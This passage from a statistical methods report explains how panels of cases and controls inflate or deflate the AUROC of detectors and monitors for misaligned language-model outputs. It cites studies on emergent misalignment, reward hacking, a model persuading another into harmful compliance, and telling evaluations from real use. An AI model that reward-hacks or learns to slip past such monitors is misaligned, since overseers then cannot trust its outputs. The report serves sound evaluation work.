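*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* compares three language models as judges of misalignment, using a sample chosen to be hard. The models rated the same 400 answers from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The author then labelled 100 of the answers by hand, favouring those on which the judges disagreed or whose scores were close to the cut-off. GPT-4o was usually right when it called one of these answers misaligned, but it missed some that the author had labelled misaligned. GPT-OSS flagged fewer, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged so few that the author found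 it almost unusable at that cut-off. The author warns that the sample doesn't estimate how the judges perform on all 400 answers. The judges would probably agree with the author more often on the full set, because it has a larger share of clear examples.

### Finding cases with a related judge or score

Even an auditor who follows a consistent rule and keeps every case found can end up with an easy panel, because blatant cases are easier to find. Suppose the judge in the financial example flags 90% of the blatant cases and 20% of the subtle ones. It finds 34% of all cases, and 53% of those are blatant instead of the natural 20%. With the natural mix of controls, the panel gives an AUROC of 0.83, which is 0.10 too high.

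Judges can differ greatly in how many cases they find. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, GPT-4o scored 396 of the 400 answers and marked 39 as misaligned, while GPT-OSS marked 23 and Llama-3.1-8B marked 2. If the stricter judges flagged mainly the worst answers, panels built from their labels would have fewer cases, and those cases would be easier to separate from controls.

A judge that responds to the same features as the detector can inflate the AUROC even if the proportions of blatant and subtle cases are right. If both respond to a hostile tone, the subtle cases the judge finds will be the more hostile ones, which the detector also scores highly.

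In the extreme version, the auditor finds cases with the detector itself. Suppose reviewers read only answers with an audit score above 1, and the auditor treats all the others as aligned. In the financial example, the reviewers would read about 21% of the answers and find 53% of the cases. Every case in the panel would score above 1, so the measured sensitivity at that threshold would be 100% instead of 53%. The measured AUROC would be 0.93 instead of 0.73.

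Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, describes the ideal study as one that compares a test's results with those of a reference standard applied to the same patients. Verification is partial when some patients never receive the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues explain that giving it only to people who test positive inflates sensitivity, because the cases the test misses are never found, and lowers measured specificity.

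The direction of the error depends on how the auditor treats the unread answers. If the auditor leaves them out of the panel instead of counting them as aligned, the controls also score above 1. The AUROC in the example then falls to about 0.66, because the panel no longer contains the many aligned answers that the detector scored low.

Cases can also be misaligned answers that an existing monitor missed. Suppose a company already blocks answers with scores above 1, so users report only misaligned answers that scored lower. The AUROC for those cases against the natural mix of controls is 0.51. A new detector that resembles the old monitor will therefore do badly on this panel, but one that works differently won't be penalized in the same way.

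A related error, which medical researchers call incorporation bias, is using the result of the test being evaluated to help make the diagnosis. This was the most common problem with the reference standards in the Lyme review, where many studies used blood test results to decide who had the disease. Auditors can introduce the same bias by showing reviewers the audit score, since a high score may prompt a reviewer to look harder for something wrong.

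Knowing where an output came from can also influence a reviewer. In Elie and Coste's data, pathologists read the smears once under normal conditions and again without the clinical history. At the referral clinic, specificity was 60% in the first reading and 77% in the second. The missing history may not explain the whole difference, because the second reading also used two independent pathologists who had to settle their disagreements. Elie and Coste still attribute the spectrum bias between settings in the first reading to the information the pathologists had. A file name or system prompt that identifies an output's source could influence a language model used as a detector in the same way.

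### Cases and controls from different models

When a model rarely misbehaves, one shortcut is to take cases from a deliberately misaligned copy and controls from the original. A detector can then separate cases from controls by telling the two models apart, even if it can't identify misaligned outputs.

Suppose a detector scores every answer from the copy 1 and every answer from the original 0. Its AUROC is 1 if the cases come from the copy and the controls from the original, but 0.50 if both come from the copy. Now suppose the pool contains equal numbers of answers from the two models, and that 20% of the copy's answers and none of the original's are misaligned. About 44% of the aligned answers come from the copy, and the AUROC is 0.78. Only the comparison within the copy shows that the detector doesn't separate the copy's misaligned answers from its aligned ones.

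Results about whole models can make this mistake more likely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features. They named one the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Its average change in activation over 44 prompts perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their study.

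That is a result about models, and averaging over prompts makes models much easier to separate than answers. Suppose a score has an AUROC of only 0.65 on single answers from the two kinds of model. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances and the answers are independent, the average over 44 answers has an AUROC of

Φ(√44 × Φ⁻¹(0.65)) ≈ 0.995.

A feature can therefore separate a modest number of models perfectly but still separate their answers poorly. Wang and colleagues had also ranked features partly by how much their activation rose in nine misaligned models, so the perfect result isn't an independent test of the feature. However, they found that a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features, which makes a chance finding less likely.

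The feature can also be active when no answer is misaligned. Its activation rose substantially in a model fine-tuned on a dataset that was only 5% incorrect, although measured misalignment was still 0%. It was also more active in a model trained to exploit the scoring of coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues reasonably see this activation as a possible early warning about a model. But in a panel of individual answers, these models' answers would all be controls, and high activation on them would lower the AUROC.

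Differences in source don't always help the detector. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The evaluation transcripts came from the model being tested, but the real-use transcripts came from a mixture of models. A check on the effect of this mixture had six models each judge about 50 real-use transcripts from each of the six. The identity of the generating model explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. All the judges tended to see transcripts from Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models.

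Li and colleagues adjusted for this by grouping the real-use transcripts by model family and type of interaction. They rescaled the scores in each group to match those of real-use transcripts from the judge's own family, then averaged the rescaled and original scores with weights of 10% and 90%. The adjustment raised the AUROC, bringing it closer to the AUROC for real-use transcripts from the judge's own family alone. Mixing sources had therefore lowered the AUROC, presumably because the style of some real-use transcripts made them look like evaluations. Using real-use transcripts only from Claude and evaluation transcripts only from GPT would probably have raised it instead.

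Having the same model rewrite the end of every transcript may not remove the traces of each transcript's source. When Li and colleagues deleted and regenerated up to nine of the final messages, the original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance, with no steady decline as they regenerated more messages.

### Cases and controls from different elicitation methods

Auditors can also obtain cases by instructing a model to misbehave and controls by giving it neutral instructions. If they label each output by the instructions the model received, they test whether a detector can recognise the effects of those instructions, which may differ from recognising misbehaviour.

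In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) separated these two tasks using 360 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply answered a prompt meant to induce a bad trait (sycophancy, encouraging the user's dependence or inventing memories), and the other answered a matching neutral prompt. The exposure label recorded which prompt was used. The manifestation label recorded whether a language model judged the trait to be present in the reply, which it did for 61.4% of the replies to trait-inducing prompts.

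Shin then compared two detectors on both labels. One was a classifier that read the internal representation of a small model with 146 million parameters, and the other was a much larger language model. In the basic comparison, the classifier gave a continuous score, while the large model gave only a yes-or-no answer. Two further comparisons put the detectors on the same kind of scale.

| Output format | Label | Small model | Large model |
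|---|---|---|---|
| Score against verdict | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| Score against verdict | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give scores | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.834 |
| Both give scores | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both give verdicts | Exposure | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| Both give verdicts | Manifestation | 0.660 | 0.811 |

In the first comparison, changing the label from exposure to manifestation reversed the ranking of the two detectors. With matched formats, the ranking no longer reversed, because the detectors were statistically indistinguishable on exposure and the large model was clearly better on manifestation. Changing the label still moved the gap between the detectors by 0.17 to 0.24 in the large model's favour in all three comparisons.

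Exposure labels can be misleading. About 221 of the 360 replies to trait-inducing prompts showed the trait, compared with about 4 of the 360 replies to neutral prompts. A detector that always judged correctly whether a reply showed the trait would therefore have an AUROC of only about 0.80 on the exposure label. The small model scored just as high, at 0.804, even though it was much worse at recognising the behaviour.

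Shin acknowledges a separate weakness in his manifestation results. A single language model produced the labels, so the large model's score of 0.958 partly measures how well two language models agree. People would have to check the labels to show how much of the large model's advantage is real.

### Length and format

Cases and controls can differ in length or format even if they come from the same model and prompt. Suppose misaligned content raises the mean score by 1, and the scores of answers of the same length have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC for a case and a control of equal length is then 0.76. If the cases are longer than the controls and the extra length raises their scores by another 0.8, the AUROC rises to 0.90. If the extra length instead lowers their scores by 0.8, the AUROC falls to 0.56.

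Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) report an extreme example in *PSYCHOPASS*. They generated 7,525 conversations in which one language model tries to persuade another to comply with a harmful request, then trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The classifiers used each conversation's path through an embedding space, where texts with similar content lie close together, and reached an AUROC of 0.991.

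Conversation length explained nearly all of this. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, whereas failed attacks continued to the eight-turn limit. Ozmen and Majumdar removed the number of turns from the classifiers' inputs, but this did not remove the length effect. The AUROC remained near 0.991 because the total length of the path, which grows with every turn, gave the classifiers almost the same information.

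They then dropped conversations shorter than six turns and cut the rest to their first six, which left 2,926 conversations. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the embedding and classifier. That is still better than chance, so the paths contained some information besides length.

The restriction also changed which successful attacks were compared. Going by the percentages in the paper, it kept nearly all of the roughly 2,290 failed attacks but only about 640 of the 5,240 successful ones. The excluded attacks had succeeded quickly and may have been easier to recognise even at equal length. Length clearly accounts for the 0.991, but the 0.65 to 0.70 applies to slow successes and may understate how well the classifiers could do on all successful attacks. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths and using the gap to judge how serious the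 problem is.

A detector may legitimately use length if misaligned runs are longer in ordinary use, just as it may use the prompt when it has to rank outputs across prompts. In the attack data, however, the difference in length was an artefact of a rule that stopped successful conversations early. A monitor that has to act during a conversation can't know how many turns the conversation will have, so an AUROC based on the final length is a poor measure of how well the monitor would work.

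Differences in format can also inflate separability. In Hao and Andrews's experiments, a judge wrongly marked some answers in JSON or SQL as misaligned. If such answers are used as cases and the controls are in ordinary prose, a detector that recognises code will rank the cases above the controls, even though the answers contain nothing harmful.

### Wrong labels

Labelling errors that have nothing to do with the audit score pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let A be the AUROC with correct labels, a the fraction of the panel's cases that are really aligned, and b the fraction of its controls that are really misaligned. If the errors are independent of the score within each true class,

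measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½).

If 20% of the cases are mislabeled and all the controls are labeled correctly, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will have a measured AUROC of 0.82. When misaligned answers are rare, usually few randomly drawn controls are mislabeled. But many of the cases may be, because a judge's precision falls as misaligned answers become rarer, just as a detector's does. Human review of every flagged answer is therefore particularly valuable.

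Labeling errors related to the detector's score can raise the AUROC instead. In the financial example, suppose a judge mistakes borderline answers for misaligned ones. The detector separates these false cases from ordinary controls with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for subtle cases. Adding them to a panel of subtle cases and ordinary controls would raise the measured AUROC because the detector also tends to give borderline answers high scores. Pavlou and colleagues similarly note that an imperfect reference standard can make a medical test look better or worse, depending on whether the two tend to be wrong about the same patients.

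The direction was clearly downwards in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Xpert tests for DNA from tuberculosis bacteria, whereas the traditional method is to grow the bacteria in a culture. Spinal samples often contain few bacteria, so culture misses many infections.

| Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
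|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical diagnosis or a combination of tests | 77% | 100% | 213 |
| Culture alone | 94% | 62% | 26 |

When culture alone was the reference standard, patients whose infection Xpert had found but culture had missed counted as false positives. The two rows come from partly different studies, but Ye and colleagues attribute the low specificity mainly to culture being an imperfect reference. In an audit, a detector's correct detections could likewise be counted as false positives if the judge overlooked subtle misalignment. The auditor can check for this by having people reread the highest-scoring controls, along with a random sample of the others so that corrections aren't limited to apparent false alarms.

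### The size of the effect in medical studies

Lijmer and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of this inflation by comparing different studies of the same medical tests, using 218 evaluations from 184 studies. Pavlou and colleagues report that the case-control studies overestimated performance about threefold compared with studies that followed a single clinical population.

The threefold difference is in the diagnostic odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that sensitivity or the AUROC tripled. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, which gives an odds ratio of 16. Tripling it to 48 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%. If the odds ratio D is the same at every threshold, the AUROC is

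D(D − 1 − ln D)/(D − 1)²,

which rises from 0.87 to 0.94 in this example. The same multiplication would have a smaller effect on a test that was already nearly perfect.

The later *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. In studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 37.3. The estimate is in the expected direction, but the interval is too wide to confirm the inflation or establish its size. Studies that didn't enrol eligible patients consecutively had odds ratios 1.5 times as high. Studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, instead of by their symptoms, had odds ratios roughly half as high.

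An auditor can't use these averages to correct a panel's results. The mixture formula implies that inflation depends on how scores differ between subtypes and on which subtypes are missing, so it should vary from test to test, and it does vary between individual reviews. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, which examined a blood marker for severe infection, reports an AUROC of 0.90 for six studies that included healthy people among the controls and 0.85 for four that didn't. The review describes the accuracy as similar and didn't test the difference, but the gap is in the direction expected from easier controls.

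*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of systems that detect bone death in the hip, found no such advantage for healthy controls. Eight studies with healthy controls had an AUROC of 0.96 and an odds ratio of 111, whereas four studies whose controls had other diseases had an AUROC of 0.97 and an odds ratio of 423. Sensitivity was also lower with healthy controls (89% versus 95%). Changing the controls can't affect the sensitivity of a fixed detector at a fixed threshold, so the studies must have differed in other ways, perhaps in their patients or in how they trained their systems. Those differences could have hidden an effect of the controls.

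Ye and colleagues also checked whether the choice of controls had inflated their results. When they removed the four studies with separate control groups from the nine in their main analysis, sensitivity changed from 77% to 80%, specificity from 100% to 99% and the odds ratio from 213 to 280. The case-control studies therefore didn't noticeably inflate the combined result, although the confidence interval for the new odds ratio, 69 to 1,130, includes values as low as about a third of the original. Specificity was at least 96% in every study in the main analysis, so easier controls could hardly have raised it.

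## Reading an AUROC that rests on few cases

Chance affects the AUROC even when the auditor selects cases and controls at random. Ten cases are a small sample of the misaligned outputs a model could produce, and another ten would have given a different AUROC. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If auditors drew new samples many times and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the AUROC of the sampled population.

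### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that needs only the AUROC, A, the number of cases, m, and the number of controls, n:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

The first term, A(1 − A), is the variance of a single case-control comparison, ignoring ties. It would be the only term if all mn comparisons were independent, but comparisons that share a control tend to have the same result, because a high-scoring control outscores most cases. Q₁ is the probability that two random cases both score above the same random control. It would equal A² if those two comparisons were independent, so Q₁ − A² measures their dependence. Similarly, Q₂ is the probability that one random case scores above two random controls, and Q₂ − A² measures the dependence between comparisons that share a case.

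Hanley and McNeil simplified these two probabilities by assuming that the scores follow exponential distributions, which gives

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. With 10 cases and 10 controls, the variance is (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.64)/100 = 0.0104. The standard error is its square root, 0.102, and the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.102, or 0.60 to 1.00. Treating the 100 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of only 0.04.

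| Cases | Controls | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.084 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 40 | 160 | 0.044 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

A variant of the standard error formula in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) divides by (m − 1)(n − 1) instead of mn and makes a small correction for ties. With 10 cases, 10 controls and no ties, it gives a standard error of 0.113 and an upper confidence limit of 1.02, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

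These intervals account for sampling error but not for bias in how the cases were chosen. In the financial-advice example, the AUROC for the natural mix is 0.73, but a panel of 1,000 blatant cases and 1,000 ordinary controls would give an interval from 0.977 to 0.989.

### How many controls to use

As the number of controls grows, the variance approaches (Q₂ − A²)/m, which depends on the number of cases. That is why unlimited controls barely improve on 40 controls in the table. Adding ten cases would help much more, since a panel of 20 cases and 20 controls has a smaller standard error than one of 10 cases and any number of controls.

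The limit of 0.084 depends on assuming exponential scores. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, Q₁ and Q₂ are both about 0.687, and the standard error with 10 cases falls from 0.100 with 10 controls to 0.078 with 40 and 0.069 with unlimited controls. Four controls per case then give a standard error about 12% above the minimum for 10 cases, so adding more controls reduces it only slightly. An auditor who wants to measure a very low false positive rate still needs many more controls.

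The best ratio is different when the auditor can choose both numbers. Dong, Tang and Rosenberger (2012), in *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials*, start from the fact that the variance of an AUROC in large samples has the form vₓ/m + vᵧ/n, where vₓ comes from differences among cases and vᵧ from differences among controls. For a fixed total number of subjects, the variance is lowest when

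m/n = √(vₓ/vᵧ).

In a comparison of two tests, the best ratio was close to one case per control for normal scores and about 1.5 cases per control for exponential ones. The best ratio therefore depends on a distribution that researchers may not know in advance. One proposal is to run the first part of a study, estimate the two variances and adjust the ratio for the rest. In data from 135 cancer patients and 218 people without cancer, the first 60 from each group suggested a ratio of 1.53. With the same total of 353 people, that ratio would have given a 50.9% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two AUROCs, compared with 43.8% for the original ratio.

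An audit is usually limited by its budget rather than by a fixed total number of examples, because cases cost more than controls. If a case costs c₁ and a control c₀, the best number of controls per case is √(vᵧc₁/vₓc₀). With the prices used earlier, each of the 40 cases costs $12.50, including its share of the screening, and each control costs $7. If the two variances are equal, the best ratio is about 1.3 controls per case. If cases were ten times rarer, each would cost about $57.50 and the best ratio would be 2.9. Four controls per case would be optimal only if a case cost 16 times as much as a control. These ratios assume that the auditor can find more cases by paying for more screening. If only ten cases are available, four controls for each is a sensible choice.

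### DeLong, bootstrap and permutation methods

DeLong's method estimates the variance from the scores themselves, so it doesn't assume a distribution. For each case, the auditor calculates the fraction of controls that score lower, and for each control, the fraction of cases that score higher, counting ties as one half. The variance of the AUROC is

s²(cases)/m + s²(controls)/n,

where s² is the sample variance of these fractions in each group. In the first example in this report, with three cases and four controls, the fractions are 1, 0.75 and 0.625 for the cases and 0.33, 0.83, 1 and 1 for the controls. The standard error is 0.19, which gives an interval from 0.41 to 1.17 around the AUROC of 0.79.

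The auditor can keep the limits between 0 and 1 by calculating the interval for the logit of the AUROC, ln[A/(1 − A)], and converting the limits back. The standard error on the logit scale is the AUROC's standard error divided by A(1 − A). The interval for the seven outputs becomes 0.28 to 0.97. For an AUROC of 0.80 with 10 cases and 10 controls, the same method changes the Hanley-McNeil interval from 0.60–1.00 to 0.53–0.93.

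Simulations support the logit conversion. In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, 95% intervals from three standard methods contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time at a sample size of 40 and a true AUROC of 0.90. The logit interval contained it 95% to 96% of the time. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) combined DeLong's variance with the logit and found coverage close to 95% in samples as small as 63, which is still far more than ten cases and ten controls.

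The bootstrap is the most common alternative. A program draws cases and controls from the panel with replacement, recalculates the AUROC, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap can only reuse scores already in the panel, so it can't represent kinds of case that the auditor didn't find.

Banks have a similar problem when they test credit scores on portfolios with few defaults. In the simulations of *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), bootstrap intervals were too narrow with 20 defaulters or fewer. Normal-approximation intervals did better, though their coverage was still below the stated level. They worked reasonably well with 10 defaulters but not necessarily with 5.

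A permutation test checks only whether the scores are related to the labels at all. The auditor shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled AUROC is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. In a matched panel, the auditor has to shuffle within each prompt. An unmatched panel with 10 cases and 10 controls has only 184,756 possible label assignments, so a program can try them all. An AUROC of 0.80 on that panel has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. The test is exact at any sample size, but it doesn't measure how good the detector is.

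The number of random shuffles in a permutation test limits how small its p-value can be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses 10,000 shuffles and counts the real arrangement as one more, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001.

### Perfect separation

All the interval methods above fail when every case scores above every control. The AUROC is then 1.00 in every bootstrap sample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The DeLong and Hanley-McNeil variances are also zero, and the logit of the AUROC is undefined.

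An exact binomial interval still works for independent matched pairs. Suppose a panel has eight prompts, each with one case and one control, and the case scores higher in all eight pairs. If the probability of a win is A, the probability of eight wins is A⁸. The lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the value at which this probability is 2.5%:

0.025^(1/8) = 0.63.

Winning all eight pairs is good evidence of some signal, since guessing would produce eight wins or eight losses less than 1% of the time. But it is also compatible with a detector that ranks the case first in only 63% of pairs. To raise that lower confidence limit to 90%, the auditor would need about 36 wins without a loss, and to raise it to 95%, about 72.

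*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, a study of a blood test for sepsis, reports an AUROC of 1.000 in validation data from only 53 subjects. These subjects formed 700 case-control pairs, and treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval from 0.995 to 1.000. The study rejects that interval because the pairs reuse the same subjects. It could form only 25 pairs without using anyone twice, and from these it reports a one-sided lower limit of 0.887. This limit is conservative because it ignores the other 675 comparisons. An auditor with an unmatched panel can calculate a limit in the same way.

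A bootstrap interval can also stay at 0.5. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scoring rubrics of medical benchmarks penalise errors. They took answers written by a language model, had another model insert one error into each, and checked whether the rubric gave the original a higher score. They report the paired AUROC for each of 13 error types, and the number of pairs varies greatly between types.

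| Type of error | Benchmark | Pairs | AUROC | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to seek information | HealthBench | 6 | 0.335 | 0.167 to 0.500 |
| Failure to seek information | HealthBench Professional | 14 | 0.607 | 0.500 to 0.714 |
| Missed contraindication | HealthBench | 44 | 0.761 | 0.670 to 0.841 |
| Under-triage | HealthBench | 55 | 0.846 | 0.773 to 0.909 |
| Fabricated evidence | HealthBench | 436 | 0.516 | 0.489 to 0.542 |

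The first row has six pairs, of which four are ties and two are losses. With no wins, no bootstrap sample can have an AUROC above 0.5, so we can't use the upper limit to judge whether the true value is higher. The second row has three wins, eleven ties and no losses, so no sample can fall below 0.5. If we leave out the ties, three pairs remain, and three flips of a fair coin would all match 25% of the time.

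Farrow and colleagues warn against interpreting results for error types with fewer than 30 pairs. When they used two other models to insert the errors, the AUROC for failure to seek information on HealthBench was 0.60 with one and 0.50 with the other, instead of 0.335, again from only 5 to 10 pairs each. The width of an interval also depends on how many pairs are ties. For dosage errors on HealthBench Professional, 193 pairs gave an interval of only 0.482 to 0.518 because nearly 93% of them were ties.

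### Several answers to the same prompt

The formulas above assume independent outputs, but answers to the same prompt share its subject, its difficulty and any tendency it has to draw misaligned answers. In a matched panel, the cases from one prompt are also compared with the same controls, so one unusual control affects all of those comparisons. Ignoring this dependence doesn't change the AUROC but makes its interval too narrow.

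Under a standard approximation, if each prompt supplies k cases and the results for two cases from the same prompt have correlation r, the variance is 1 + (k − 1)r times as large as for independent cases. Suppose 40 cases come from five prompts, eight from each, and r is 0.3. The variance is then 3.1 times as large, so the 40 cases give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

The usual solution is to bootstrap whole prompts. The program draws prompts with replacement, keeps all the cases and controls from each, and recalculates the AUROC. If it draws a prompt twice, it treats the copies as separate prompts when calculating the within-prompt AUROC. With five prompts, the bootstrap has only five units to resample, however many answers each prompt has.

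*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* shows how large the effect can be. It reports a misalignment rate of 27.7% for 2,100 answers to 83 prompts. Resampling the prompts gave an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%, about 3.5 times as wide as the interval of about 25.8% to 29.6% expected if the answers had been independent. It was wider because the rate ranged from zero on some prompts to nearly half on others. By this measure, the 2,100 answers carried about as much information as 170 independent ones. Another of the study's test sets had 5,200 answers to only eight prompts.

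The unit of analysis can also change a conclusion. The same study tested whether restricting a model's weight changes during fine-tuning would make it less misaligned. Counting each of 195 test items separately gave a p-value of 0.033. Grouping the items by prompt gave a larger estimated effect but a p-value of 0.052.

Farrow and colleagues used similarly structured data, with 1,921 pairs from 458 HealthBench questions. They randomly chose one pair per question each time they resampled, and reported an overall AUROC of 0.599 with an interval from 0.571 to 0.628. Treating all the pairs as independent would have made the interval about half as wide.

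Resampling prompts doesn't cover every source of variation. If the detector is a trained probe, retraining it from a different random starting point may change its scores, so the interval applies only to that one probe unless the auditor trains several and includes the differences between them.

### Picking the best of many detectors

Auditors often try a probe on every layer of a model, or try several questions on a language model, and report the version with the highest AUROC. If they choose the version and measure its AUROC on the same cases, the result tends to be too high, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

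Suppose an auditor tests 32 useless detectors on 10 cases and 10 controls. Each detector's AUROC has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.132. If the detectors' scores are independent, the best of the 32 will have an AUROC of about 0.77 on average. With 100 cases and 100 controls, it would be about 0.58. Probes on neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so searching 32 layers would inflate the best AUROC by less, but that inflation too grows as the number of cases falls.

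*Just Ask Jev* measured this inflation on its benchmarks for detecting alignment failures. Each benchmark had 15 to 40 strategies, each a different way of questioning the detector and combining its answers. The study split the items in half, chose the best strategy on one half and measured its AUROC on the other. It did this for 20 splits, keeping items with the same source together so that near-copies couldn't appear in both halves.

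Questions tailored to the behaviour improved the AUROC over a generic question by a median of 0.006, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Choosing and testing the strategy on the same items would have overstated the tailored questions' AUROC by 0.008, more than the improvement itself. These benchmarks averaged more than 160 items each, so the 0.008 figure can't be used to estimate the overstatement on a panel with ten cases.

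The study includes a benchmark in its summary figures if at least five of its items have the rarer label, which is a low cut-off. With five cases and unlimited controls, the Hanley-McNeil standard error for an AUROC of 0.80 is still 0.12.

Splitting a panel of ten cases in half leaves five for the test. If the test also has five controls, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.15. Averaging over many splits makes the result depend less on any one split but adds no cases. Auditors usually do better to choose the layer or question using other data, such as outputs from a deliberately misaligned model, and keep the scarce cases for a single test. If they have already searched the panel, a permutation test can account for the search. It shuffles the labels many times, repeats the entire search after each shuffle, and compares the best real AUROC with the best shuffled ones. This corrects the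 p-value, but the best real AUROC is still inflated by the search.

### Reading typical results

*Hacking or Just Failing?*, the reward-hacking study described earlier, has only 14 exploit attempts and 29 honest failures. With these counts, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an approximate interval of 0.46 to 0.82 for the small monitor's AUROC of 0.64, and 0.65 to 0.95 for the more capable monitor's AUROC of 0.80.

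The small monitor's interval includes both 0.5 and 0.80, so the data don't show whether it can detect exploits. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* warns that with ten or fewer defaulters, a score that works can look useless because its interval often includes 0.5. The interval for fabricated evidence in the table above also includes 0.5, but its upper limit is 0.542, which rules out anything better than very weak detection of those errors.

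The capable monitor's interval excludes 0.5, which is reasonable evidence that it detects something. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 ranks the wrong run higher in about a third of pairs, and one with 0.95 does so in a twentieth. This evidence could justify a larger study, but not a claim that the monitor is good. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* calculates that a study needs 412 subjects, half of them cases, to have an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.85 when the true AUROC is 0.90. If 0.5% of outputs were misaligned, finding 206 cases would take about 41,000 outputs.

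Sensitivity at a fixed threshold is just as uncertain. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* tested an image classifier on 50 patients, 12 of whom had malignant tumours. Finding 11 of the 12 gives a sensitivity of 91.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%.

### Comparing two detectors on one panel

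The intervals for the two reward-hacking monitors overlap, but that doesn't settle whether one is better. Both monitors scored the same runs, so an unusually easy set of runs would probably have raised both AUROCs. This shared variation cancels out of the difference between them. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

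The monitors' AUROCs differ by 0.16. The interval for this difference would be −0.08 to 0.40 with no correlation, −0.01 to 0.33 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.03 to 0.29 with a correlation of 0.7. The two AUROCs and their separate intervals are the same in all three, so readers need the scores of the individual runs, or an interval for the difference, to know whether the capable monitor is better.

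DeLong's method can directly estimate the interval for the difference between two detectors' AUROCs. For each case, the auditor finds the fraction of controls that score below it under each detector and subtracts one fraction from the other. The auditor does the equivalent for each control, then calculates the interval from the variances of these differences. With the bootstrap, the auditor resamples the prompts, recalculates both AUROCs on the same resample, and records the difference each time.

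Farrow and colleagues measured how much the AUROC fell when they removed the criteria that check specific facts from a set of rubrics. On 195 pairs with hard-to-spot errors, it fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the paired interval for the fall was 0.077 to 0.187. Treating the two results as independent would have made that interval about a third wider.

*Just Ask Jev* compared its detector with a standard language-model scorer on 1,360 human-labelled responses to harmful requests. The detector's AUROC was 0.971 and the scorer's was 0.929, and resampling the prompts gave an interval of 0.016 to 0.070 for the difference. The scorer used only nine levels, which produces many ties, so the study also rounded the detector's scores to nine levels. The detector's AUROC was still 0.962, which suggests that its finer scale explained little of the advantage.

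## Estimating performance on ordinary outputs

If the auditor used only cases that a judge flagged, even a narrow confidence interval describes only the misaligned outputs the judge can find. To draw conclusions about the model's ordinary outputs, the auditor must also look for cases the judge missed and know how likely each output was to enter the sample.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

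Inverse-probability weighting counts each sampled output 1/π times, where π is the chance that the auditor would select it. An output with a 1 in 20 chance of selection therefore counts 20 times.

The method weights each sampled output by 1/π, where π is the output's probability of being sampled. Let y be any number attached to an output, such as 1 for a case and 0 for a control. The output contributes y/π to the weighted total if it is sampled and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is π × y/π = y. On average, the weighted total of the sample therefore equals the total for the whole pool.

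With weights wᵢ for the cases and wⱼ for the controls, the AUROC becomes

weighted AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ h(Sᵢ⁺, Sⱼ⁻) / (Σᵢ wᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼ),

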